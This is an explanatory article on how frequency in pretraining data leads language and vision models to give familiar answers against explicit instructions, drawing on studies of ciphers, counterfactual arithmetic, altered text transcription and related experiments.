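# When pretraining frequency overrides explicit instructions in language and vision models

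## What it means for a familiar pattern to override an instruction

Language and vision models sometimes produce a common phrase, fact or picture when a user has clearly asked for an uncommon one. Suppose a user types "Copy this line exactly: Mary had a little goat", and the model instead writes the line from the nursery rhyme, "Mary had a little lamb". The model makes this mistake even though the request contains the correct answer and the model is well able to copy five words.

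A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next. To write an answer, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model makes these predictions across a very large collection of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the tokens that really came next more probable. Nearly every text that contains "Mary had a little" continues with "lamb", so nearly all the adjustments from those texts make "lamb" more probable after that phrase. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, examined more than 1,400 snapshots of models in pretraining. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in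 the models' word-level behaviour: how frequent a word is, how probable it is after the few words before it, and how close its meaning is to the context.

After pretraining, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers adjust the weights learned in pretraining using example answers, human preferences or rewards, which shapes how the model responds to users.

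A model's weights are fixed by the time a user types a prompt. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Inverse Scaling* that the model then has two sources of information, what training stored in the weights and what the prompt contains. A useful model needs both. In *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that can correctly name Austria's official language but can also go along with a user who writes "Pretend the official language of Austria is Tagalog". The two sources conflict when the weights favour one answer and the prompt calls for another.

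### Prior, default and override

A prior is a model's tendency, learned in training, to favour some outputs over others, and it can be weak or strong. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that after the words "Mary had a little" a model gives "lamb" a probability of 0.95 and "goat" a probability of 0.0001. The ratio is 9,500 to 1, and its natural logarithm, the log-odds, is about 9.2, where zero would mean that the two words are equally likely. An instruction to copy "goat" must shift the log-odds by more than 9.2 before "goat" becomes the likelier word. An instruction can therefore have a large effect and still fail. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) defines a "persuasion score", which measures how much a given context changes a model's probabilities for the answers to a question. Nguyen and colleagues measure how far the context moves those probabilities towards a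 chosen target.

A default is the answer, format or configuration that a model produces when the prompt does not specify one. A user who asks for the rhyme about Mary gets "Mary Had a Little Lamb", and a user who asks for advice may get a bulleted list. Defaults are useful because they save users from specifying every detail, and they do no harm as long as an instruction can override them.

An override is a failure in which the output follows a familiar pattern even though the prompt clearly asks for something else and the model shows signs of having understood it. Here, "understood" means only that the model can restate the changed condition or answer a simple question about it. Other papers have different names for the same or a similar failure. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reasoning rigidity", and *When Models Ignore Definitions* (2026)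 uses "semantic override" for conflicts between the usual meaning of a logical operator and a new definition in the prompt.

### Failures that look like override

A user who gets "lamb" instead of "goat" cannot tell from that one answer whether the model misread the request. The user can check by asking which animal appears in the line. If the model answers "goat" but still copies out "lamb", misreading is a much less likely explanation. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) included comprehension checks of this kind in their tests for *Reasoning or Reciting?*.

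Jang and colleagues looked for the evidence in the model's written reasoning. They altered competition mathematics problems and logic puzzles so that the familiar solution no longer worked. A second language model then judged whether the first 15 paragraphs of each attempt reflected the altered conditions. Their adjusted score leaves out the attempts that did not:

adjusted score = correct attempts that reflected the conditions ÷ all attempts that reflected the conditions

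On altered problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave the right answer in 46% of attempts. It missed the conditions in about a quarter of the attempts. It was right in 59% of the rest, so misreading explains some of the failures but leaves many unexplained.

Comprehension also comes in degrees. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies requests such as naming the capital of France without using the word "Paris", to which models often reply "Paris". According to the paper, a failure to understand negation does not fully explain this. When models complied, the instruction had lowered the probability of the forbidden word. When they failed, the instruction had lowered that probability much less or not at all, and in 27% of failures it had raised it. A correct answer to a comprehension question therefore shows that the information is available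 to the model, but not how much it influences the model's response to the instruction.

A model can also understand a request but lack the skill to carry it out. *ICLWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that must follow a rule given by the user, measures both understanding and execution. Before acting on computer tasks, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the rule, but it succeeded in only 57.7% of the matching runs. On robot tasks, the figures were 98.0% and 19.6%. Misreading the rule can hardly explain these gaps. But they don't show that a familiar pattern overrode the rule, because an agent that cannot control a robot arm will fail under any rule.

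A model that lacks the necessary skill will also make errors on tasks that need the same operations but have no competing familiar answer. For the goat example, such a task would be to copy "Anna sold a small goat". A related approach is to change a familiar rule but keep the operations the same. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) gave models a written commentary on a soccer shootout and asked who had won, first under normal scoring and then under a rule that awards the point for a miss. Both versions require the same counting, so extra errors under the changed rule are hard to blame on arithmetic.

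Refusal is a separate behaviour that developers train into models during post-training. Open refusals are easy to recognise, and Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, counted them separately from transcription errors. A model trained to be safe may also soften or change content without comment, which is harder to spot. One way to test for this is to replace the sensitive content with something harmless while keeping the request just as unusual. If the failure disappears, safety training is the likelier cause. Refusal is not a serious candidate in the nursery rhyme case because developers have no reason to train models to avoid mentioning goats.

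The remaining case is a request that permits the familiar answer. If the user had written "Give me the line about Mary and her goat", a reply with "lamb" would be a defensible correction. Experimenters can guard against this by giving the same items to people. McKenzie and colleagues had crowd workers answer at least 50 sampled items per task, and the workers agreed with the intended answer every time on all four tasks in which a strong prior opposes the prompt. Experimenters can also add a clarifying sentence and see whether the failure persists. When an altered puzzle had several plausible answers, Jang and colleagues told models to find the simplest valid solution. Even careful experimenters can miss an ambiguity. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) rewrote 30 riddles to remove the trick but found during scoring that some still allowed a clever answer, so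 they accepted any logically valid answer.

### What counts as evidence

An experiment establishes an override only if the model succeeds on the familiar version of the task, it shows some sign of having understood the changed condition, and its errors match the familiar answer.

Success on the familiar version is meant to rule out a missing skill, but a model can also succeed from memory. A model that could not copy at all might still reproduce the real nursery rhyme perfectly. Fascendini and colleagues found some evidence of this with riddles. The better a model could recite a riddle from its opening words, the more likely it was to solve that riddle and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. A neutral item, like the line about Anna, avoids this problem because a model can't pass it from memory.

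Evidence that a model understood the instruction rules out plain misreading, but it doesn't explain why the model then went wrong. To blame a familiar pattern, we also need to see that the errors match the familiar answer. If the model had written "Mary had a little boat", the nursery rhyme would not explain the mistake. In Albright and colleagues' study, one group of models fell from 93.7% correct under normal scoring to 84.6% when misses earned the points. In a separate analysis, models tended to be less certain when they were wrong, and Albright and colleagues concede that such errors may be chance and do not establish a pull towards real soccer. Other studies do show responses that follow the familiar pattern. In Fascendini and colleagues' experiment, 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there, and in *Vision Language Models are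 Biased* (2025) about 75% of answers about altered pictures matched the familiar answer.

If a model must choose between the correct answer and the familiar one, as in several of McKenzie and colleagues' tests, every error automatically matches the familiar answer. The sign of an override is then accuracy below the 50% that guessing would give.

Lee and colleagues ran the real experiment that comes closest to the goat example. They took 1,455 single pages of web text in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters and turned the pages into clearly legible images. Fifteen systems then transcribed them. The word "standard" might appear as "sdanartd" (inner letters shuffled), "stsndord" (lookalike letters) or "xkpmewqi" (random letters). In a closer test, the researchers highlighted one word per page and asked a single model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to read it:

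| Condition of the highlighted word | Read exactly as printed | Replaced by the original word |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.4% | not applicable |
| Inner letters shuffled | 69.2% | 4.9% |
| Lookalike letters | 62.8% | 6.0% |
| Random letters | 76.2% | 0.0% |

The model succeeds on familiar text, and it replaces an altered word with the original only when the two still resemble each other. With random letters, there is no familiar word to return to, and the model makes no such replacements. A prior would produce this pattern, although the percentages are small and most of the other errors were ordinary near misses.

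The evidence of understanding is weaker. At some stages of processing, the model gave a shuffled word about twice as much attention as the intact one, and Lee and colleagues conclude that it notices the change but fails to act on it. The extra attention shows that the change affected the processing, but not that the model could have reported a misspelling if asked.

The instruction was ambiguous here too. The standard prompt asked only for all the text on the page, and many users would welcome a corrected typo. When the researchers told two models that the page might contain scrambled words and that they must not correct any, the additional errors caused by the altered text fell by roughly 30 to 50%. With Qwen3-VL-4B, shuffled words added 2.04 percentage points to the share of wrong words under the standard prompt and 1.07 under the stricter one. Some of the apparent override was therefore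 probably a reasonable reading of an ambiguous request. The remaining errors are better candidates for override, but this measure also counts mistakes that have nothing to do with familiar words.

### Defaults that come from post-training

Even when an override is well documented, the source of the prior may be unclear. The preference for "lamb" almost certainly comes from pretraining, but a habit of answering in bullet points may not. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark led by ByteDance, attributes such habits to the example answers used in post-training, which follow an idealised format. Its 1,012 questions ask for the reverse: code without comments, text with intentional flaws, advice without lists, and deliberately wrong answers. On the English questions, the best of the 2025 models tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 75.7%. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 34.4% overall and zero on deliberately wrong answers.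 These scores show that the habits are hard to override, but not where they came from, because all the models had been through post-training and correct answers presumably outnumber deliberately wrong ones in pretraining text too.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining from those of finetuning. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and finetuned some copies of each on its own set of example answers and others on the other model's set. Then they measured 32 cognitive biases, among them the framing effect, in which a choice changes with the wording of the same facts. The models' biases were more alike when they shared a pretrained base than when they shared example answers, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pretraining. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping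 by base scored 0.104 and grouping by examples 0.028. Both values are low, so the groups overlap a good deal, but the same pattern appeared with two other models, Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B. Cognitive biases are not overrides, and these are small models, so the method is more applicable to overrides than the specific numbers are.

Post-training can also strengthen an existing prior. McKenzie and colleagues tested whether models could repeat sentences that contained small errors, and larger models often did worse than smaller ones. Performance fell more steeply with size in two series of models that developers had trained further on human ratings.

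The most direct way to trace a particular override is to run the same prompt on the model as it was before post-training. A preference for "lamb" over "goat" comes from pretraining if that version already shows it, and from post-training if only the finished assistant does. Companies seldom release the earlier versions of their strongest models, so outsiders usually have to infer where those models' overrides come from.

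## How frequency in the training data shapes the answer

Language models tend to do deterministic tasks, in which each input has exactly one correct output, better when the task is common or the answer is a likely piece of text. By contrast, a calculator that can multiply by 9/5 can also multiply by 7/5, and a program that reverses the words of a sentence works equally well when the result is nonsense. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted this pattern in language models from the way pretraining works. They argued that the effects of learning to predict text remain when a user asks for something quite different, and they named three probabilities that should affect accuracy.

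Task probability is the chance that a randomly chosen piece of text illustrates the task. A model trains on more examples of common tasks than of rare ones.

Output probability is how likely the correct answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question was. Its effect follows from Bayes' rule, which splits the probability of an output into two parts (the vertical bar means "given"):

P(output | input) is proportional to P(input | output) × P(output)

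The first part measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. In a deterministic task, only the correct output fits and all others score zero on the first part, so the second part should make no difference. But a model learns the fit imperfectly from examples, so some wrong outputs score slightly above zero. The more common these outputs are as text, the more likely the model is to produce one of them instead of the correct output.

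Input probability is how likely the text of the question is. McCoy and colleagues expected it to matter less, because it matters only when the task depends on something the model must have learned about that particular input. Birthdays are an example, since nobody can work out a date of birth from a name. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the public figures in the most frequently mentioned group and 23% of those in the least frequently mentioned group.

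### A cipher worked letter by letter

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet, starting again at A after Z. Rot-13 shifts by 13 places and rot-2 by two. People use rot-13 on online forums to hide spoilers and puzzle hints, and it is about 60 times as common in web text as rot-2. This is how the word "owl" looks in each:

| Letter | Position in the alphabet | Rot-13 | Rot-2 |
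|---|---|---|---|
| o | 15 | 28 − 26 = 2, which is b | 17, which is q |
| w | 23 | 36 − 26 = 10, which is j | 25, which is y |
| l | 12 | 25, which is y | 14, which is n |

The ciphers rot-13 and rot-2 turn "owl" into "bjy" and "qyn". Decoding either one means counting each letter back through the alphabet, by 13 places for rot-13 and by two for rot-2, so rot-2 needs less counting. But when McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, telling it the shift and showing it an example, it decoded about half of them from rot-13 and only 2% from rot-2. GPT-4 could spell 99.9% of a sample of 1,000 words, so difficulty identifying individual letters does not explain the failures.

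The effect of output probability is clearest in a test where the researchers changed one word in an ordinary sentence. One altered sentence, encoded in rot-13, was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". In rot-13 the two words differ by a single letter, "bjy" against "bja", and the final "y" can only stand for "l". Across the test, GPT-4 produced the ordinary sentence more often than the altered one. This closely resembles writing "lamb" when the user asked for "goat", because the model can do the task and its errors match the familiar text.

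The same study compared common and rare versions of several other tasks. The accuracies below are for GPT-4 as it was in June 2023:

| Task | Common task or likely answer | Rare task or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 into an ordinary sentence, or into jumbled words | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words to give an ordinary sentence, or jumbled words | 97% | 53% |
| Write Pig Latin with the commonest ending, or with a rare one | 42% | 23% |
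| Join the first letters of seven words, or the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Calculate (9/5)x + 32, or (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |

Pig Latin is a children's code that moves the opening consonants of a word to the end and adds "ay". Its variants differ only in how they treat words that begin with a vowel, so "art" becomes "artway" in the most common version and "arthay" in the rare one. GPT-4's accuracy was 19 percentage points lower on the rare version, although the two differ by only a single letter in these words. All these scores are old and provide little evidence of what current models can do. GPT-4 also had to answer directly, and letting a model write out its steps can raise accuracy substantially.

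The pair of formulas shows a different kind of failure. The first converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is therefore common on the web, while the second has no special use. For x = 328, GPT-4 correctly gave 622.4 with the first formula, but with the second it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. If the familiar formula had overridden the unfamiliar one, GPT-4 would have answered 622.4 again, so it seems to have attempted the right calculation and made a mistake. The numbers in the answers don't explain the difference in accuracy, because GPT-4 still scored 44% with the first formula and 0% with the second when the researchers chose inputs that gave both formulas the same answers.

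Frequency can therefore cause errors both by making a familiar answer more likely and by leaving the model with little practice at the unfamiliar task. That lack of practice makes the model rely even more on familiar answers. For example, when GPT-4 had to decode rot-10, a rare cipher, it sometimes produced famous quotations. It decoded one sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be, or not to be". The model could extract so little from the coded text that it had almost nothing to guide it except what people commonly write.

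### How strong an instruction has to be

The two parts of Bayes' rule also give a simple way to calculate when an instruction should win. For two competing answers, written in log-odds:

log(posterior odds) = log(prior odds) + log(evidence ratio)

The prior odds are the odds of the first answer against the second before the model takes the instruction into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The evidence ratio is how many times more likely the user would be to give that instruction if they wanted the first answer than if they wanted the second.

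Suppose a model starts with odds of 60 to 1 that a user who mentions a shift cipher means rot-13 and not rot-2, in line with their frequencies on the web. The natural logarithm of 60 is about 4.1, so rot-2 starts at −4.1. The instruction "shift by two" then has to make up the difference:

| Evidence ratio in favour of rot-2 | Its logarithm | Posterior log-odds | Probability of rot-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
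| 1 (no evidence) | 0 | −4.1 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 3.0 | −1.1 | 25% |
| 60 | 4.1 | 0 | 50% |
| 600 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| 5,940 | 8.7 | 4.6 | 99% |

An instruction with a ratio of 20 makes rot-2 about 15 times more probable, but the model still chooses rot-13 three times out of four. A ratio of 20 is very low for a plain instruction, though. If people who want rot-13 write "two" by mistake once in 10,000 requests, and people who want rot-2 nearly always write it, the ratio is close to 10,000 and rot-2 should win more than 99% of the time. Odds of 60 to 1 therefore can't explain a failure alone, and the model must also be getting much less evidence from the instruction than a careful reader would.

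This calculation is an idealised model of behaviour, and nobody measured these quantities inside GPT-4. McCoy and colleagues say they do not claim that language models actually compute a prior. GPT-4's errors on rot-2 also do not fit a simple contest between two ciphers. Decoding a rot-2 message as rot-13 would produce gibberish, such as "Ltaa" for "Well", but GPT-4 turned "Well, if they don't come, so be it" into "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it." The competition was between possible sentences, and the same calculation applies to them. If "own" is 1,000 times as likely as "owl" after "a bridge of their", the coded letters must favour "owl" by more than 1,000 to 1 for GPT-4 to choose "owl".

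There is some evidence that the formula describes real models well. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted a version of it to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. To get the model to answer questions in character, for example as a narcissist, which it rarely does unprompted, they put up to 128 example answers in the prompt. They also shifted the model's internal activations towards or away from the character by varying amounts. For amounts left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the real ones. As the examples accumulated, behaviour changed slowly at first and then abruptly, as the formula predicts when growing evidence overtakes a strong prior.

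A written instruction may change a model's answer less than its wording suggests. In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), every model tested initially favored heads. The researchers then described the coin's bias in statements such as "When I flip coins, they land on heads X% of the time." This had little effect on models without instruction training, which still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%, whatever X was. Instruction-trained models did somewhat better. Showing the models actual flips worked better than describing the coin. Three flips helped considerably, although even 100 did not eliminate the error. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models update on examples roughly as Bayes' rule requires, and that most of the remaining error comes from their initial preference.

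### Whether frequency is really the cause

In the cipher results, accuracy correlates with frequency, but the frequencies are estimates. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues searched C4, a public collection of web text, for phrases such as "rot-13" and "Caesar cipher", and removed false matches by hand, such as a gene called ROT2. This method counts how often people mention a cipher, which may differ from how often they write in it. The Pig Latin counts, taken from another public collection called the Pile, were tiny, with 68 examples of the most common ending and 8 of the rare one. One result also fits the counts badly. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences in rot-1 and 76% in rot-3, well above its score for rot-13, although rot-13 is by far the most common of the three in C4. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have learned from a different mix of documents,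 with more texts that explain ciphers and fewer forum posts than C4.

Rare tasks may also be harder in themselves. Reverse alphabetical order is about 150 times rarer than alphabetical order in C4, and GPT-4 sorted 32% of word lists correctly in reverse order against 80% in the usual order. But people also find the alphabet harder backwards. Lists of numbers served as a control, because web texts mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending, so sorting backwards is not difficult in itself. Rot-13 is a cleaner control because 13 is half of 26, which makes encoding and decoding the same operation. GPT-4 still decoded 51% of ordinary sentences correctly and encoded only 21%. The difference is in the output, since decoding produces English while encoding produces strings like "Jryy".

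When a model's training data are public, researchers can count frequencies instead of guessing at them. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the training text of the model GPT-J-6B. They asked the model to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, with two worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. Even for the adjacent numbers 23 and 24, accuracy differed by more than 20 points. In a simpler task, converting decades to years, the gap disappeared once the prompt contained eight examples and the model was almost always right. This is consistent with the argument from Bayes' rule that frequency matters only while the model is unsure.

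Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim. Frequent terms can also be easier for other reasons; round numbers, for instance, are both common in text and easy to multiply. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), a later study of open models and their training data, also reports only a correlation. It found that models recognise a fact more readily when the more frequently mentioned name comes first than when it comes second, and that this asymmetry correlates strongly with how often the names occur.

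To show that frequency is a cause, researchers have to change the training data and measure the effect. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, tested two versions of OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data and intermediate snapshots are public. They went back to an early snapshot, edited the text that came next and repeated that stretch of training. When they removed documents that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as "Paris" and "France", the models learned fewer of the targeted facts. When they moved such documents earlier, the models learned more of the targeted facts, and sooner. Learning of other facts hardly changed in either case. Joint mentions are only one of several causes, however, because accuracy without those documents stayed at least 30 points above what always guessing the most common answer would achieve. Learning stopped completely only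 when the researchers removed every document that mentioned either name, which was up to 44% of the text.

Nadkarni and colleagues also changed something closer to a prior, models' frequent assumption that "she" refers to the person in a sentence whose job is stereotypically female. They reduced this bias by swapping the pronouns in training documents that mentioned the relevant jobs. *Train Once, Answer All*, another 2025 study of pretraining, uses an algorithm that adjusts how often facts appear during pretraining so that the model has learned them by the end.

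These experiments leave open how much of the trouble with rare tasks comes from rarity and how much from difficulty. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, varied the two separately. They first trained small artificial networks on a mixture of 32 tasks. Each task consists of features, the separate patterns a network has to pick up to solve it. The value of learning a feature turned out to be

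utility = frequency of the task × error that the feature removes

and a network with room for N features ends up with the N most useful. A feature of a task that is ten times rarer must remove ten times as much error to earn the same place. With difficulty held equal across the tasks, the narrow networks still did badly on the rare ones. They did learn a little each time a rare task appeared, but later training on common tasks erased it before the next example came along. The researchers then added invented tasks to the pretraining text of OLMo models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters (weights). Only the larger models learned the tasks that were both rare and complex.

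How often a pattern appears in training text only partly explains a model's preference for it, according to *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026). English speakers say "explain the rule to me" and avoid "explain me the rule". The study further trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on text altered to change how often ten verbs appeared in such conventional and unconventional patterns. Tripling the conventional pattern strengthened the model's preference for it by 0.73 on the study's scale, while tripling the unconventional pattern weakened that preference by only 0.29. This suggests that an established preference may be easier to strengthen than to weaken with the same amount of text, but ten verbs in one very small model are thin evidence for a general rule.

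The most direct test so far is *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, November 2026). The researchers trained models of 163 million parameters from scratch on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The training text of OLMo 2 mentions France about three times as often as Brazil. Early in training, the models tended to pick the name they had seen more often, so they would answer "France". Later they favoured either the first or the last name in the question, and with enough practice examples they learned to compare the areas. When the researchers selected different training text so that every country appeared about equally often, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker and the models learned to compare areas sooner. With natural frequencies, some of the preference lasted, and even late in training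 the models were more accurate when the right answer was the more frequent name.

Chan and colleagues found the same order of stages in OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters. At the earliest snapshot of the largest model, frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. A model that early in training probably understands little of the question, so this is not yet an override. The evidence for the large models is also only observational, because nobody has retrained a model of that size on text with evened-out frequencies. In the small models, evening out how often countries appeared meant choosing different documents, which also changed the topics.

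## Familiar tasks with changed rules

Few researchers can retrain a large model to find out how much its performance depends on its training data. An easier method is to take a task the model does well, change one of the rules, and see how far its accuracy falls. Wu and colleagues did this with 11 tasks in 2023, and later studies have reused some of their test items.

They treat a task as a function f that turns an input x into an output y under a "world" w, meaning the conditions in which the task takes place:

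y = f_w(x)

For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the number base. The default world is the set of conditions behind most examples of the task in text, which for addition means base 10. A counterfactual world changes one of these conditions, such as by using base 9. The procedure stays the same, but the right answers change. A model that had learned to add in general would do about equally well in both worlds. If the task is equally hard in both worlds and the model does much worse in the counterfactual one, part of what it learned works only under the usual conditions.

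The base is the number at which a column is full and passes one on to the next column. In base 10 the digits 27 mean two tens and seven. In base 9 they mean two nines and seven, which is 25 in ordinary numbers. Here is 27 + 35 in both:

| Step | Base 10 | Base 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Right column: 7 + 5 is twelve | one ten and 2: write 2, carry 1 | one nine and 3: write 3, carry 1 |
| Left column: 2 + 3 + 1 | 6 | 6 |
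| Answer | 62 | 63 |

A model that adds in base 10 out of habit answers 62 to both questions. Some sums, such as 21 + 34, involve no carrying and have the same answer in both bases. Wu and colleagues left out all such sums, so a model that ignored the instruction would score zero.

### Four models and a comprehension check

The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 1.3 and the second-largest version of Google's PaLM-2, all available in early 2023. The tasks covered arithmetic, programming, grammar, logic, directions, drawing, music, chess and the card game SET. On most tasks, the models answered once with a plain prompt and once with "Let's think step by step" added.

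Each counterfactual task also had a comprehension check, a simple question whose answer has to differ between the usual rules and the changed ones. Otherwise, a model could pass by applying the usual rules. For number bases, the question was which number comes next. In base 9, 30 comes after 28 because 8 is the highest digit. Half of the 200 items ended in the highest digit and half ended in 0, so a model had to carry only when necessary.

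These are GPT-4's results on four of the tasks, with step-by-step prompting:

| Task and change | Usual rule | Changed rule | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers in base 9 | 98.2% | 38.6% | 90.0% |
| Predict what a program prints when lists are numbered from 1 | 73.5% | 24.8% | 90.9% |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal when knights and bishops have swapped places | 87.8% | 53.6% | 100% |
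| Place objects in a room when the compass directions are rotated by 180 degrees | 98.0% | 9.0% | 100% |

The programming task uses ThonPy, an invented language that is identical to Python except that it numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. One of the programs adds up the even numbers at odd-numbered positions. Given the list 4, 88, it returns the number at position 1, which is 88 in Python and 4 in ThonPy. The prompt explained the new rule and gave ten lines of examples. The comprehension check asked for simple lookups, such as item 4 of "qrstu", which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy. GPT-4 was also worse at writing programs in ThonPy, with 40.5% accuracy on 53 problems where the numbering matters, compared with 82.5% in Python.

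The other three models usually scored lower, and they often failed the checks too. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted the output of ThonPy programs in 10.6% of cases and passed only 25.9% of the simple lookups, so its failures may show only that it never understood the rule.

### Which of these failures look like override

The chess task shows why a low score under a changed rule doesn't prove that a model followed the ordinary rule. Half of the 400 openings were legal only from the ordinary starting position and half only from the swapped one, so a model that kept using the ordinary position would have got every answer wrong. GPT-4 named the squares of the swapped pieces correctly every time but scored 53.6% on the openings, about chance. It was either guessing or switching between the two positions.

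The base-9 result is just as hard to interpret, because the score of 38.6% doesn't show how many of the wrong answers were the base-10 sum. Some may be ordinary mistakes in a procedure that GPT-4 rarely encountered in training, like its failures with unusual temperature formulas.

The rotated-compass task provides better evidence. A typical prompt put a microwave on the south side of a kitchen, a fridge on the west side and a coffee machine on the north side, and asked for coordinates. GPT-4 placed all three objects correctly in 9 of 100 rooms, while random placement would succeed in about 17. A score below chance suggests a systematic error. In two other versions of the task, GPT-4 scored 71% when only north and south changed places, but 23% when only east and west did. It seems to have kept putting east on the right, as nearly every map does.

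In the same answer, GPT-4 had to restate the new directions, and it did so correctly in all 100 rooms. That makes misreading unlikely, although GPT-4 could have passed this check by copying the directions from the prompt. The ThonPy check, by contrast, requires the model to run a little code, so a model can fail it despite understanding the rule.

The logic task also provides some evidence that familiar beliefs influence models' answers. The models had to decide from a set of premises alone whether a conclusion followed. Wu and colleagues separately asked each model which of the statements were true. All four models tended to be right more often when the correct answer agreed with their own judgment of whether the conclusion was true.

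### Why bases 8 and 16 are easier than 9 and 11

GPT-4's scores in five bases are the most detailed results in the study:

| Prompt | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| Step by step, 1 worked example | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
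| Step by step, 4 worked examples | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| Step by step, 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
| Comprehension check | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

When given no examples, GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Programmers use bases 8 and 16 as shorthand for binary, and hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. Wu and colleagues infer that GPT-4 had probably seen far more of bases 8 and 16 in training. Results on other tasks fit this inference. GPT-4's best altered guitar tuning was drop D, which many guitarists use. Swapping north and south hurt its performance relatively little, and that swap matches the way several plotting libraries draw their axes.

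The changed tasks may simply be harder, and Wu and colleagues accept that they cannot rule this out. Base 11 needs an extra digit, for example, and sums in base 9 are slightly longer on average. But frequency explains GPT-4's results across bases much better than difficulty does. Difficulty of this kind should rise or fall steadily with the size of the base, whereas GPT-4's accuracy when answering directly was 82% in base 8, 23% in base 9, 100% in base 10, 38% in base 11 and 63% in base 16.

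The objection is stronger for music. GPT-4 had to name a particular note of a famous tune, such as "Mary Had a Little Lamb", in either the usual key of C major or another key. It was right 64.3% of the time in C major and 44.9% in other keys. A musician might recall the note in C major and then shift it to the new key, and some of the lost accuracy could come from that extra step. Wu and colleagues reply that relying on the usual key in this way may itself be a sign of overfitting, where the model has learned the usual version too specifically.

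### What worked examples change

With sixteen worked examples, GPT-4 did as well in base 8 as in base 10, but it was still more than 11 points behind in the other three bases. These gaps may have remained because the examples showed how to add column by column but stated the single-digit sums without explaining them, in lines such as "In base-11, 5+8=12." Base 9 has 45 different pairs of digits to add, and 16 two-digit sums can show at most 32 of them. GPT-4 had to work out the rest or rely on what it had learned in training.

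The base 8 results support this explanation. One example raised GPT-4's accuracy from 60% to 97%, so the model could probably already do the single-digit sums and needed only an example of the layout. In bases 11 and 16, one example lowered accuracy. Wu and colleagues suspect that the letters used as extra digits caused the drop.

The examples may also have helped by making it clearer that the user meant the unusual base. But GPT-4 passed at least 90% of the comprehension checks without any examples, so seeing the procedure probably helped it more.

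Wu and colleagues expected little improvement beyond 16 examples because the gains were shrinking. Their reasoning is convincing for base 9, which gained under 3 points between 8 and 16 examples, but less so for base 11, which still gained 7. GPT-4 might have come closer to its base-10 score with 50 examples.

### Slower people and transferable skill

People also find unfamiliar rules harder. Most adults would add more slowly in base 9 and make more mistakes if hurried. Wu and colleagues hypothesize that people with enough time to check their work would get the sums right, so the new rule would slow them down more than it would reduce their accuracy. If this is correct, the fair comparison is with a model that also has time to work.

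In 2023, step-by-step prompting was a limited way to give models time to reason, and it did not always help. It raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 by 15 points but lowered it in base 8 by 22, possibly because the model had memorised many base 8 answers without a reliable method for deriving them.

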